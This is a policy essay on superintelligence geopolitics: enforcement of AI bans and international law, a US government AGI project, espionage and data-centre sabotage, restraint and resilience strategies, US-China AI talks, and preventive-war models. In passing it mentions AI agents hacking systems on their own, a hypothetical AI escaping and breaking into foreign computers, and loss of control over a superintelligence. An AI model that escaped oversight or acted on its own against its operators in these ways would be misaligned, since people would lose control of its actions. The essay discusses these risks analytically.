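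Force against a forbidden training run would be hard to justify even under Webster's test. The run is not an armed attack, and its owner may intend no harm. Some lawyers now treat a threat as imminent when the victim has one last chance to stop it, which could cover a laboratory on the verge of an intelligence explosion. That reading would hardly cover the first run above 10^24 operations, a limit that Scher and colleagues deliberately set below the level they expect to be dangerous. International law also allows a state to plead necessity when it faces a grave danger that does not come from an attacker. Lawyers cite the example of Britain bombing the wrecked oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967 to burn its cargo, but they do not generally extend the plea to bombing another country.

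The argument is stronger against members, because they would have agreed to the rules in advance. The African Union's founding treaty allows intervention in a member state over genocide or war crimes, but the African Union must decide collectively, whereas Article XII lets one government act on its own judgement. Outsiders have not agreed to the rules, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Some readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* defended Yudkowsky's air strikes as ordinary treaty enforcement. Others replied that nobody can enforce a treaty against a country that never signed it. A commenter on a repost of the essay knew of no treaty that authorises force against an outsider that has not attacked first. Yudkowsky concedes that such a commitment would be extraordinary.

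The Security Council could solve the legal problem by declaring an AI project a threat to peace and authorising force, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto this. Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that the veto lets a single state block essential enforcement (Koplow, 2016). He wants a lawful alternative to Council authorisation in cases of severe human rights abuses and nuclear disarmament. A coalition against superintelligence would face the same obstacle, and no such alternative exists.

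Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. They say their precedents show what states can do but don't show that it works. Precedents also don't make an action lawful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether Operation Epic Fury, the later American campaign against Iran, had any basis in international law.

Even in a lawful war, armed forces may attack only military objectives. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), written after Iran hit Amazon's data centres in March, argues that a commercial data centre may be a military objective in some circumstances if it supports military uses of AI. A data centre that trains a civilian model would be harder to justify as a target.

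### A nuclear-armed state outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues hope this case will not arise. They expect nearly every country to follow once the United States and China agree, partly because only members could buy AI chips. But they admit that sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Britain, the United States and China believing that a large Russian cluster might kill everyone. He thinks they would not let it go ahead even if they were sure of nuclear retaliation, and that war is more likely if Russia expects them to back down. Russia might doubt their threat however clearly they stated it. Commenters on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* cited Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria as attacks that did not lead to war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Russia also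 would not have promised to forgo retaliation, because only members of the ban make that promise.

Whether the plan is reasonable depends largely on how likely catastrophe is. One commenter considered it reasonable for someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom and "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the risk below 20 per cent. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough, since societies take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. But that figure is for the future of AI as a whole. A single cluster slightly above a cautious limit would be much less likely to end the world, while bombing it could start a nuclear war within days. Supporters of the ban can answer that tolerating one breach would invite others. Even so, Article XII requires proportionality, which would seem to rule out bombing a nuclear power over a minor breach.

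### A false accusation

Under the draft, an accused member must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders a surprise inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that other members will wait for the result, but they accept that no agreement can make a frightened government do so.

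The process could miss violations. The Council needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on their own soil. Sensitive military sites, which are likely to arouse the most suspicion, may get lighter checks. Forbidden research can also trigger Protective Actions, but it would be hard to prove. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it.

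Another of their precedents is Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A government that hid a data centre for ordinary military reasons could likewise appear to be violating a ban on superintelligence.

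If the Council later found that an attack was unnecessary, it could call for sanctions on the attacker or order it to hand over AI hardware. The draft does not provide for compensating the victim. The Council's consensus rule would also seem to let the United States or China block a verdict against itself.

Scher and colleagues rely on the public statement, the narrow aims and the later review to discourage abuse. Under their proposal, the United States and China would also run separate verification programmes, and both would receive all the information the coalition's inspectors collect. This should help each country rebut a false charge from the other. A smaller country accused by both would have much less protection, because it has no seat on the Council and no right to see all the evidence.

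## Staying ahead by bringing AI development under the security state

A ban would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, but another group of writers wants it to extend that lead and use part of it to make superintelligence safe. They argue that the first power to build superintelligence will set the terms for everyone else, and that only a government can stop rivals from stealing the technology. The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

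### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the technology that decided the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He expects such a lead to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Fearon disputes this, and the Gulf War comparison does not support it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

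He wants democracies to win because a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, with an obedient robot army and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty. He considers a safety treaty fanciful. Under the arms-control agreements of the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If a lead of a few months in AI could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, a government could gain one by cheating on a treaty.

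Another essay, *IV. The Project*, predicts that Washington will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, rather than be nationalised outright. The government might deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option.

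One of his reasons is that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies. He would also rather have an elected government than a chief executive in command of what he regards as a weapon, although a state project would bring its own domestic dangers. He also argues that no competing company can slow down alone. If one delayed a training run for safety tests, another American company could overtake it. A country may be many months ahead of its rival while its best company is only weeks ahead of the next one. A government that merged the laboratories could use the whole national lead for safety work. This is the strongest part of his case, because a responsible company could not do the same.

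Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, and the United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. His model is the nuclear order, in which countries that renounced the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, and it tested its own bomb three years later. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, five countries had nuclear weapons. The deal therefore needs a US lead so large that China sees no hope of catching up.

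### The Commission's recommendation and American policy since

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put a similar idea first among its 32 recommendations. The Commission asks Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It expects AGI to surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

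All 12 commissioners approved the report. The Commission's recommendation on AGI seeks a lead for the United States but has no provision for safety research or for slowing down. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants a lead partly so that the United States has time to slow down and work on safety.

Washington has not followed either plan closely. Axios (2025) reported in February that both parties wanted to outcompete China, but that the Trump administration and Congress preferred light regulation of AI. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his executive order likened to the Manhattan Project. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research at the national laboratories and leaves the race to AGI to companies. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still building leading American models and releasing them under their own names. The government tested models through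 CAISI and talked more about superintelligence, but it showed little interest in the slowdown that several companies had backed.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach considers the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, however, and he expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was roughly that kind of warning, but it did not lead to a government takeover.

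### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

A lead lets the leader delay without losing the race, but it does not make AI safer by itself. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its compute to safety research. It could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead, he thinks fear of China would almost certainly push it ahead without a pause.

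Suppose American officials believe that China is 12 months behind the United States in building superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could use half its lead to pause for six months, test its systems and improve its control over them, and still finish six months before China.

Now suppose the officials are wrong and China is only four months behind. The United States pauses for six months as planned, but China finishes four months into the pause, two months before the United States. If China has not paused, the first superintelligence also arrives without the extra safety work. By the plan's own standards, this is worse than not pausing, because the United States has lost the race and the world has not gained a safer AI.

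| China's true distance behind | China finishes | The United States finishes after a six-month pause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 6 | The United States wins by six months |
| 7 months | Month 7 | Month 6 | The United States wins by one month |
| 4 months | Month 4 | Month 6 | China wins by two months |
| None, because it has stolen the model and can develop it equally fast | Month 0 | Month 6 | China wins by six months |

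An intelligence explosion would make the error more serious, because AI would progress far more than usual in two months. A cautious government would therefore plan for the shortest plausible lead. The low end of Epoch AI's estimates would allow a pause of less than four months.

Whether a pause of that length would help depends on how hard the safety problem is. If it takes decades to solve, as Yudkowsky fears, no plausible lead is long enough. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, are more hopeful that a national project could control its AI well enough. But the 12 current or former researchers they spoke to at leading laboratories typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 per cent. Harris and Harris also warn against continuing if the United States gets very close to superintelligence before it has the tools to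 control it.

### Knowing how large the lead is

Officials would have to estimate how far China is from superintelligence, which is harder than comparing chatbots because published tests cover models that companies release, and the models that matter most may be secret. Even a correct estimate could soon be out of date if Beijing concentrated its resources on a single project, as Aschenbrenner expects once it takes AGI seriously. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" in advanced technology, with the leader varying by technology.

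American officials may not know how far their own country's laboratories have progressed either. Harris and Harris report that some laboratories discouraged researchers from talking to the government, and they think Chinese spies may at times have known more about OpenAI's progress than American officials did. A government-led project would largely solve this half of the problem, because the officials deciding whether to pause could question the researchers directly.

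### Keeping the lead from spies and saboteurs

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project could work, interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a large data centre with former special forces soldiers. Their tone is hawkish, but Perrigo notes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that they do not argue for or against launching such a project. They argue that existing weaknesses could doom it from the start.

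A model's weights are the most valuable thing a spy could steal. A rival that steals them has the finished product of a training run, so the leader loses the advantage it had from that training. Secrets about training methods are valuable too. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain some of them to another in ten minutes and enable a rival to train models ten times more efficiently. After a theft, the United States could keep some advantage if it had more chips to run the model on, but it could no longer count on being months ahead.

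Harris and Harris use a security scale from the research organisation RAND, in which level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable states and level 5 their top-priority operations. They believe superintelligence would need level 5. One expert told them that even level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and that level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres. The builders would have to shield equipment that leaks information through radio signals, sound or vibration. In one demonstration, hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model just from the power use of the hardware running it.

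The supply chain is another weakness. Many transformers and other electrical components come from China, which could tamper with them or delay deliveries. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers, and an attacker who controls such a chip gains privileged access to the server. Moving production to the United States would take years.

People are even harder to secure. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, many of them in China. Harris and Harris say the Chinese government pressures people born in China through relatives who still live there. They propose strict vetting, continuous monitoring and work at remote sites, but concede that these measures would slow research and might exclude some of the best scientists. If security delayed the project by three months,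 it would have three fewer months for safety work.

Some of this evidence is hard to check because Harris and Harris rely on anonymous interviews and have redacted many details. OpenAI told Perrigo that claims about its security flaws appeared outdated, but Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that Chinese hackers have the advantage over American AI companies. China is still behind, which suggests that espionage has not erased the American lead, though it may have shortened it.

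State control would bring resources that no company has, including classified intelligence about foreign spies, but it would not guarantee secrecy. The army guarded the Manhattan Project, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

### Whether the leader would actually slow down

A government with a long lead could still refuse to slow down to reduce risk, especially if officials share David Sacks's view that every month matters. A president would have to accept a definite loss of time in exchange for a reduction in risk that nobody could measure precisely. Formal models of racing also give reason to doubt that whoever is ahead will be cautious.

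Aschenbrenner himself describes a dilemma in which officials consider delaying the next training run by three months after safety tests give ambiguous results, then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He does not say what they should do. He argues that a government project would handle such decisions better than a group of start-ups, but he is not confident that it would handle them well.

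The project's design could make caution more likely. Harris and Harris want the people responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI to approve any training run that could yield powerful weapons. They also want a full-time official for AI control, with some power over development and direct access to the project's leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of an American government project. Such rules could help officials argue for a delay, but a president who feared defeat could overrule them.

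### Whether a rival would wait

The plan also depends on China not interfering while the United States extends its lead and then uses up part of it. Aschenbrenner doubts that China would hold back. He expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy turns superintelligence into military power, and he wants the government to guard against sabotage and open attack.

China would probably know where to strike the project. The specialists Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its enormous energy needs would make it impossible to hide. Spreading it over several sites would leave the links between them exposed. One former special forces soldier thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data centre, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Cheap physical protection could block the simplest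 versions of this attack. But if an attack succeeded at the project's only suitable site, a six-month outage and a six-month safety pause would together use up a 12-month lead.

Harris and Harris want security good enough for the United States to identify an attacker and credibly threaten retaliation, though they do not expect perfect protection. This conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their projects open to sabotage by other major powers. They also want the American project to work with intelligence agencies to disrupt rival projects, so China would face a campaign against its data centres as well as a race.

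Supporters of a government project reply that sabotage is just as likely if companies remain in charge, because China already spies on them and may come to see their work as a military threat. This is plausible if Beijing believes a company is close to superintelligence. Before then, a commercial laboratory leaves more doubt about American intentions than a government project whose declared purpose is a decisive lead over China.

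## Restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats

A government that fears sabotage, air strikes or a rival's growing lead may decide to act first. Some writers therefore think governments should try to make one another less afraid. They suggest that governments promise not to attack, make their own countries harder to hurt, and show that they will not use a lead in AI to crush anyone. Two of these writers, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, worked with Iskander Rehman on the critique that called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive", and each has since helped to develop an alternative.

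### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace lasted because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas under MAIM governments would stand ready to do so. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The threat of attack could also speed up the race to superintelligence, because a country that got there before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack.

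He bases his alternative on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He doubts that even a very intelligent AI would bring quick gains in biology or strategic decision-making, where many causes interact and chance plays a large part. Scientists would still have to check its discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. If he is right, no single advance would let one country overpower another, and there would be no obvious moment for a preventive attack.

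Mazarr expects a series of separate emergencies instead, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen with AI's help or a model causing serious harm on its own. In early 2026 he thought the first could come within months. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents that summer fits his forecast, and bombing another country's data centres would not have prevented it.

He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together against dangers both fear, such as biological terrorism. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI progress and accidents, partly to identify who was behind an attack. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind.

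Mazarr considers resilience most important. The United States would disperse, duplicate and harden its data centres, greatly improve its computer security, and prepare essential services to keep running when some of their systems fail. An attacker could then no longer expect to cripple the country or escape retaliation.

Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Resilience raises another difficulty, because while a hardened missile silo protects a weapon meant for retaliation, a hardened data centre also protects the research a rival fears. That is why Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects left exposed. If progress is gradual, a rival can respond to a fortified data centre by building its own, but in an intelligence explosion it might not have time.

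Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he sees little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which putting the technology to use matters as much as having the best model.

### Riding out a rival's advances

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April, proposes a way for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. The strategy would make the American AI industry better able to withstand attack, and would prepare defences against whatever military capabilities a rival's AI produces. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

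The model for this approach is how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. In the 1950s, many American bombers stood on airfields that a surprise attack could have destroyed, so commanders had reason to launch them at the first alarm. Missiles in hardened silos and on submarines could survive an attack, which gave a president time to find out whether a warning was real. By the same logic, a government that can cope with a rival's next advance in AI has less reason to bomb the laboratory that might produce it.

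*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review on a blog, describes how the government would protect and duplicate AI infrastructure and create two new bodies. A Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up the development of countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for threatening military uses. If a rival used AI to track American submarines, for example, the center would have to notice, and the agency would have to help the navy hide them again.

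According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint to AGI is a fragile strategy because it relies on too many assumptions. The United States would have to finish first, gain a large advantage quickly and keep it, while no rival attacked and American society coped with the disruption. Even if the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance of all five being right would be only about 17 per cent.

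The review also finds a contradiction in Frelinger and Mueller's argument. They doubt that spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they rely on spies to detect dangerous uses of AI in time. The two tasks differ somewhat, since a new missile defence has to be built and tested where satellites can see it, though a new cyberweapon may leave no such trace.

According to the review, the strategy would probably not be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, because spare data centres and stronger defences cost money and take engineers away from research. Jackson (*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026) suggests that some of this spending could pay for itself. If AI accidents become common, a country that handles them well will benefit more from the technology, and even a modest advantage could compound over time. Because this argument is based on scenarios, it doesn't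 show that the costs would be low, but it is a reason to study them more closely.

### How a leading state could show restraint

A country that could survive an attack might still frighten its rivals if it were far ahead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not engage in "trampling", or using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible or that restraint is the best policy, but they think restraint would serve American interests. A rival's preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won, although such a war is unlikely according to a RAND study they cite.

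Patell and Guest's proposals are mainly for the government, even though companies build the most advanced AI. Rivals may see little difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

A promise made today would have to hold after the balance of power had changed, and after leaders or their aims had changed. Patell and Guest use game theory to show how hard this is. In their model, a restrained government gains nothing from trampling a rival, while an aggressive one gains an amount V. The rival cannot tell which kind of government it faces and must decide whether to start a war before that government gains its advantage.

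Suppose V is 100 and the United States spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill, which it cannot recover. An aggressive American government ends up with 80 if it tramples its rival and minus 20 if it does not, so trampling is still worth 100 more. The rival also learns nothing about American intentions from the gesture, because an aggressive government would gladly pay 20 to avoid an early war.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. A penalty of 20 reduces the gain from trampling to 80, and a penalty of at least 100 removes it. The rival would then be safe even from an aggressive government. But the penalties that usually make governments keep their promises may be far too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer have the power to punish the United States.

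Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures because each has serious weaknesses. They regard the last three in the table as speculative.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | The rival learns about current American aims | Promises cost nothing to make |
| AI trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | The AI would refuse to help with trampling | Developers cannot yet guarantee refusals, and retraining can cheaply remove them |
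| Chips that prevent AI from gaining certain capabilities | The AI could not design the most threatening weapons | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Less secrecy within government about weapons developed with AI | More members of Congress could object to their use | The change could suggest that such weapons are on the way |
| More power for Congress over the use of force | A president would find it harder to attack alone | Short or covert operations could escape the rules |
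| Valuable assets held by a third party | The United States would lose them if it attacked | It might take them back by force |
| Weapons that work only against an aggressor | They would be useless for a first strike | Either side could try to deceive them, and the United States might keep other weapons |
| Automatic damage to key American systems after a first strike | Nobody would have to impose the punishment | A false alarm could be disastrous |

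The legal measures would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations expected to last more than a week. A first strike with AI-enabled weapons could be over much sooner and might involve no soldiers. The president can also limit advance notice of some covert operations to a small group of congressional leaders.

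Holding assets abroad is one of the more promising ideas. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The idea is promising because this loss would not depend on voters or diplomats. However, a loss that seems enormous today might matter little to a country that AI had made much richer. American leaders would also have to give another government power over an important national resource. Patell and Guest think they are very unlikely to do so at present.

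### The argument against racing

Restraint by the leader would matter less if countries did not feel they had to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against a country's interests even if that country is likely to win. The paper starts with the case for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting but both would be better off if they cooperated. Its illustrative payoffs for the United States and China are as follows, with the American payoff first.

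| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs underestimate the danger, so they lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. This makes the race worse for both countries, but racing is still the better choice for a country that expects its rival to race, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

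Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore also depends on a country being able to influence whether its rival races. They think cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could keep a rival from racing, so they do not reject every kind of threat. They mention that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of their argument. Including it could change the result. If both countries racing had a payoff of minus 1, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, but a determined rival could then race and expect the other to give way.

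They lower the payoff because they think racing increases several dangers at once. Making AI do what its operators intend would address the danger that it pursues goals of its own, but would not stop a dictator from misusing AI, a frightened rival from starting a war, or people from gradually handing over so many decisions that they lose control. Laws and international agreements would help with these problems, but governments cannot speed them up as easily as they can speed up AI research.

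Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced AI to study, so slowing AI development also slows their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubled the pace, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. Many safety tests would also lose their value if nobody was willing to stop after finding that a model was dangerous.

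Rendall and colleagues compare these dangers with those of earlier arms races, in which a country could fall behind or provoke a war. An AI race adds a third danger, that even the winner could lose control of what it has built. Rushing to win could make this more likely.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and even the United States has allowed some exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China seeks lasting dominance through superintelligence comes almost entirely from American sources. If he is right, the United States could provoke the race it fears. But a well-hidden Chinese project would also leave little public evidence, so the American government cannot safely rule one out.

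Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share safety research even without an agreement, since no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would likewise require no inspections. But the United States would have to choose carefully what to share, because a method that makes AI more reliable could also make it more useful to an army.

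### When promises cannot be checked and defences may fail

The main objection to restraint is that a rival could not verify it, and Patell and Guest accept much of this objection. China would need to know that the American AI systems it could see were unable or unwilling to help trample it, and even a harmless system could help build a more dangerous successor. China would also need to know that there were no secret systems, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

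They reply that China would not need to be certain of being trampled to attack. Suppose it rates the harm of a preventive war at 30 and the harm of being trampled at 100. It then has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30 per cent. Suppose it also sees a 70 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. The combined chance is 39 per cent, which is high enough to justify war. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 25 per cent and China would wait.

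The same invented figures show the limits of this reply. If an intelligence explosion began in the United States, China might raise its estimate of each of the first two chances to 90 per cent. The combined chance would then be about 40 per cent despite the reassurance. Restraint is therefore most likely to work early, while rivals still doubt that dominance is possible. Patell and Guest concede that restraint would be hard to make convincing once those doubts had gone, though it might need to last only until the rival caught up.

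Resilience faces a similar problem. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself, withstanding a rival's advance may only delay defeat. Mazarr answers that he expects gradual progress, and he advises continued investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an AI able to overwhelm a country limited to today's technology might not overwhelm one that was only slightly behind. A rival could stay close by stealing models or learning from their outputs. These are good reasons to doubt that one country would pull far ahead, but they offer little help if one did.

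Resilience would be even less useful against a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, and they compare humans trying to control it with gorillas trying to control humans. They therefore put more weight on avoiding a race than Mazarr, who wants the United States to keep advancing.

### The US-China talks of 2026

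The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing are an early, limited test of reassurance. Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in May and met again in September. Before one of their planned meetings, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief urged them to reset the terms of the competition. Like Mazarr, it argued that there is no single threshold at which AI gives a country a decisive advantage.

In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American government also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two governments agreed on these steps while competing hard over AI, and only a month after the CNAS report's discussion of strikes on data centres had caused an outcry in Chinese newspapers.

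An incident channel could help in the kind of emergency Mazarr expects. If an American AI system escaped and broke into Chinese computers, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing mistook it for a deliberate attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe them, and a government planning a real attack could tell the same story. The explanation would be more convincing if both countries also shared technical evidence.

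The agreement on human control of military AI that the US Treasury secretary described in November went further, but it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Patell and Guest's standard would count most of these commitments as cheap talk, because neither government would lose much by breaking its word. They still value regular diplomacy because it lets governments negotiate stronger commitments and notice when a rival is becoming more afraid. A formal promise not to attack each other's AI projects, as Mazarr proposes, would be a bigger step, especially if it came with inspections or penalties.

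## Whether states would attack a rival's AI project

Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint matter only if some government might attack another country's AI project. No government has openly done so to stop a rival from gaining power, so the evidence comes from theories of why states go to war, cases in which presidents considered attacking nuclear programmes, and exercises that simulate an AI crisis.

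### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, asked why states fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. One has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state can expect 0.5 from a war and the weaker one 0.3, so both would do better under any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7.

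Rational governments may still fail to agree, either because they misjudge each other's strength, which each has reason to bluff about, or because one can't trust the other to keep its word. Fearon calls the second a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to leave its rival alone, but it will later be able to demand more, and no court can hold it to the promise. The declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger depends on how far and how fast power shifts. The rising state can make concessions now to compensate its rival for later losses if the shift is slow, but no concession may be big enough if the shift is large and sudden.

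In a simple version of the argument, the declining state attacks if

p1 − c > (1 − d) + d · max(0, p2 − c)

Here p1 is the state's chance of winning a war now, p2 is its chance of winning later, c is its cost of war, and d is the weight it gives the future, between 0 and 1. The left side is what the state expects from fighting now, and the right side is the best peace it could get. In that peace, it gets everything for the present, weighted by 1 − d, and afterwards only what it could have won by fighting then, weighted by d. If fighting later would cost more than it gained, the state would not fight, and its rival could leave it with nothing.

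| Situation | p1 | p2 | c | d | Fighting now | Best peace | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden collapse in power | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| The same collapse, but a very costly war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | No |
| A slight decline | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.505 | No |

If the decline is slight, peace is only just possible. The rising state would have to give the declining state 95 per cent of what is at stake now to make waiting as good as fighting, and it might refuse.

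In a dispute over AI, winning would mean stopping the rival's project before it brought dominance, and the cost of war would include any retaliation. Leaders would also be unsure how much power they stood to lose. Suppose they see some chance that p2 will fall to 0.1, and otherwise expect the balance to stay as it is. If the cost of war is 0.1, attacking is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 11 per cent. If the cost is 0.4, the chance must exceed 44 per cent. At 0.5 or more, attacking is never worthwhile, even if the collapse is certain. The cost of a nuclear exchange would be far higher than that, so an attack on a nuclear power makes sense in this model only if leaders believe they can keep the fighting limited or hide their part in it.

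### The RAND study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI would create pressure for preventive war. They assumed rapid technical progress and examined its political effects through three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms.

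In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the four variables behind that judgement. Three match the bargaining model: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, and what the attacker would lose. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as open war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger. The model assumes that a stronger rival will take all it can, but a government that expects a stronger rival to be tolerable has much less reason to attack.

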